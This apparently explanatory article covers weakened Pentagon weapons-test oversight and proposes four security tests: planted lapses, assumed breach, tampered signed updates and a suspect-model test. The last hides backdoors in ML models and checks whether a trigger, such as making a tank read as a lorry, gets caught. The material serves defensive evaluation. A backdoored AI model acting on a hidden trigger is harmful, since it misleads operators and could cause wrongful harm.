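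GAO found that the remaining staff had to oversee more programmes, including some outside their expertise. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The staff warned that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though some left the list because they had finished testing or the department had cancelled or merged them. Defense News reports that the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track buying routes.

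The evidence so far shows a loss of oversight, but it does not show that a flawed weapon reached troops as a result. The 72 events in fiscal 2025 do not show that the cuts were harmless either, because that year was almost two-thirds over when Hegseth gave the order.

DOT&E's leadership supports merging tests by contractors, developers and operational testers so that flaws emerge while they are cheap to fix. That could save time without weakening scrutiny, but only if someone independent can choose the attacks and report failures. Public scrutiny has also become harder. POGO, a government accountability group, found that the office had removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website on 30 July 2026. The department called this a security measure, although anyone who knew the addresses could still open the reports on the site in mid-August.

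### A procedure for judging a system

An owner can learn more from four specific tests than from a general assurance that a system is secure. Where possible, the tests should use harmless code on an isolated copy of the system. Someone other than the builder should run them, and the owner should set the pass conditions beforehand. DTE&A, the Pentagon office for testing during development, provides a useful starting point. It expects a system to recover its critical functions and to report enough about an attack for someone to limit the harm.

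A single success is weak evidence that the defences hold. If defenders pass ten independent trials in a row, their true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. They would need 59 straight passes to bring that limit down to 5%.

To plant a lapse, testers arrange for an authorised person to plug in an unapproved memory stick or open a simulated malicious attachment. The program on the stick or in the attachment only records where it runs and sends a signal to the testers. If a blocked port stops the stick, the testers should repeat the trial on an isolated machine with the port open, so that they can test the defences behind it. They also need to know how many lapses they planted, because if staff report 12 out of 20, the security desk's own records will not show the other eight. Nobody should face punishment for the result.

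An assumed-breach test gives the testing team an ordinary user's account, then an administrator's in a second round. The target might be a marked file on the mission-planning server or a harmless command to a weapon simulator. Suppose the team needs 20 hours to reach it. Defenders who notice the team after six hours and isolate it four hours later succeed with ten hours to spare, but they fail if the same attack comes over a weekend and they take 30 hours to notice it. When a team doesn't reach the target, the system's owner should ask whether the defences stopped it or it ran out of time.

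A tampered-update test needs two altered files. Testers change the first after the supplier has signed it, so every machine should reject it. They change the second before signing, as the SolarWinds intruders did, so its signature is valid and a second build or a trial on a few machines has to catch the change. The code they add to it should be harmless and stay dormant for two weeks, to check whether the trial would detect an implant that waits before acting. Testers should sign this second file with a key that only the test machines accept, because a tampered file with a genuine signature would be dangerous if it escaped.

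The contract has to allow this testing. One test team in GAO's review could not attack a contractor's network that the weapon used, and DOT&E reported in 2022 that cloud contracts prevented independent tests of the suppliers' infrastructure.

In the first part of the suspect-model test, an independent team prepares 20 models of the type in service, hides different backdoors in ten of them and gives all 20 to the inspectors without labels. The inspectors must find the backdoors without condemning too many clean models. Even a perfect score would leave considerable doubt, because the sample is small, as TrojAI's test set was, and a real adversary may use a trigger that nobody tried. In the second part, the testers should therefore install a backdoored model in a copy of the whole system and present its trigger. If the model labels a tank as a lorry, a separate sensor or a human reviewer should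 catch the error before anyone acts on it.

| Test | Pass condition | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Planted lapse | The code does not run, or defenders isolate the machine before it spreads; staff report the lapse within the agreed time | The number of lapses planted, and timed logs from both the testers and the security desk |
| Assumed breach | Defenders stop the team before it reaches the target, and the crew can still complete its mission | The access the team received, the hours it had, the systems that were off limits and the route it took |
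| Tampered update | Machines reject the file altered after signing; checks catch the other before general release; staff can find and restore every test machine that installed it | File hashes, trial records, and the staff's list of affected machines beside the testers' list |
| Suspect model | Inspectors stay within agreed limits for missed backdoors and false alarms; the triggered model cannot cause a harmful action by itself | The kinds of trigger, the results for clean models, the exact version tested and a record of what operators did |

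A system that fails a test should be repaired, then retested with both the original attack and a variation on it. This can be quick. In fiscal 2018 DOT&E found several serious flaws at a major command, whose leaders made them a top priority. Within 60 days the command had fixed them all, and the assessment team had checked the repairs. If engineers have fixed only one flaw in 20, a new red team may get in through one of the others. Before paying for another test, an owner should therefore ask for proof that every flaw from the last one has been fixed and the repair checked.
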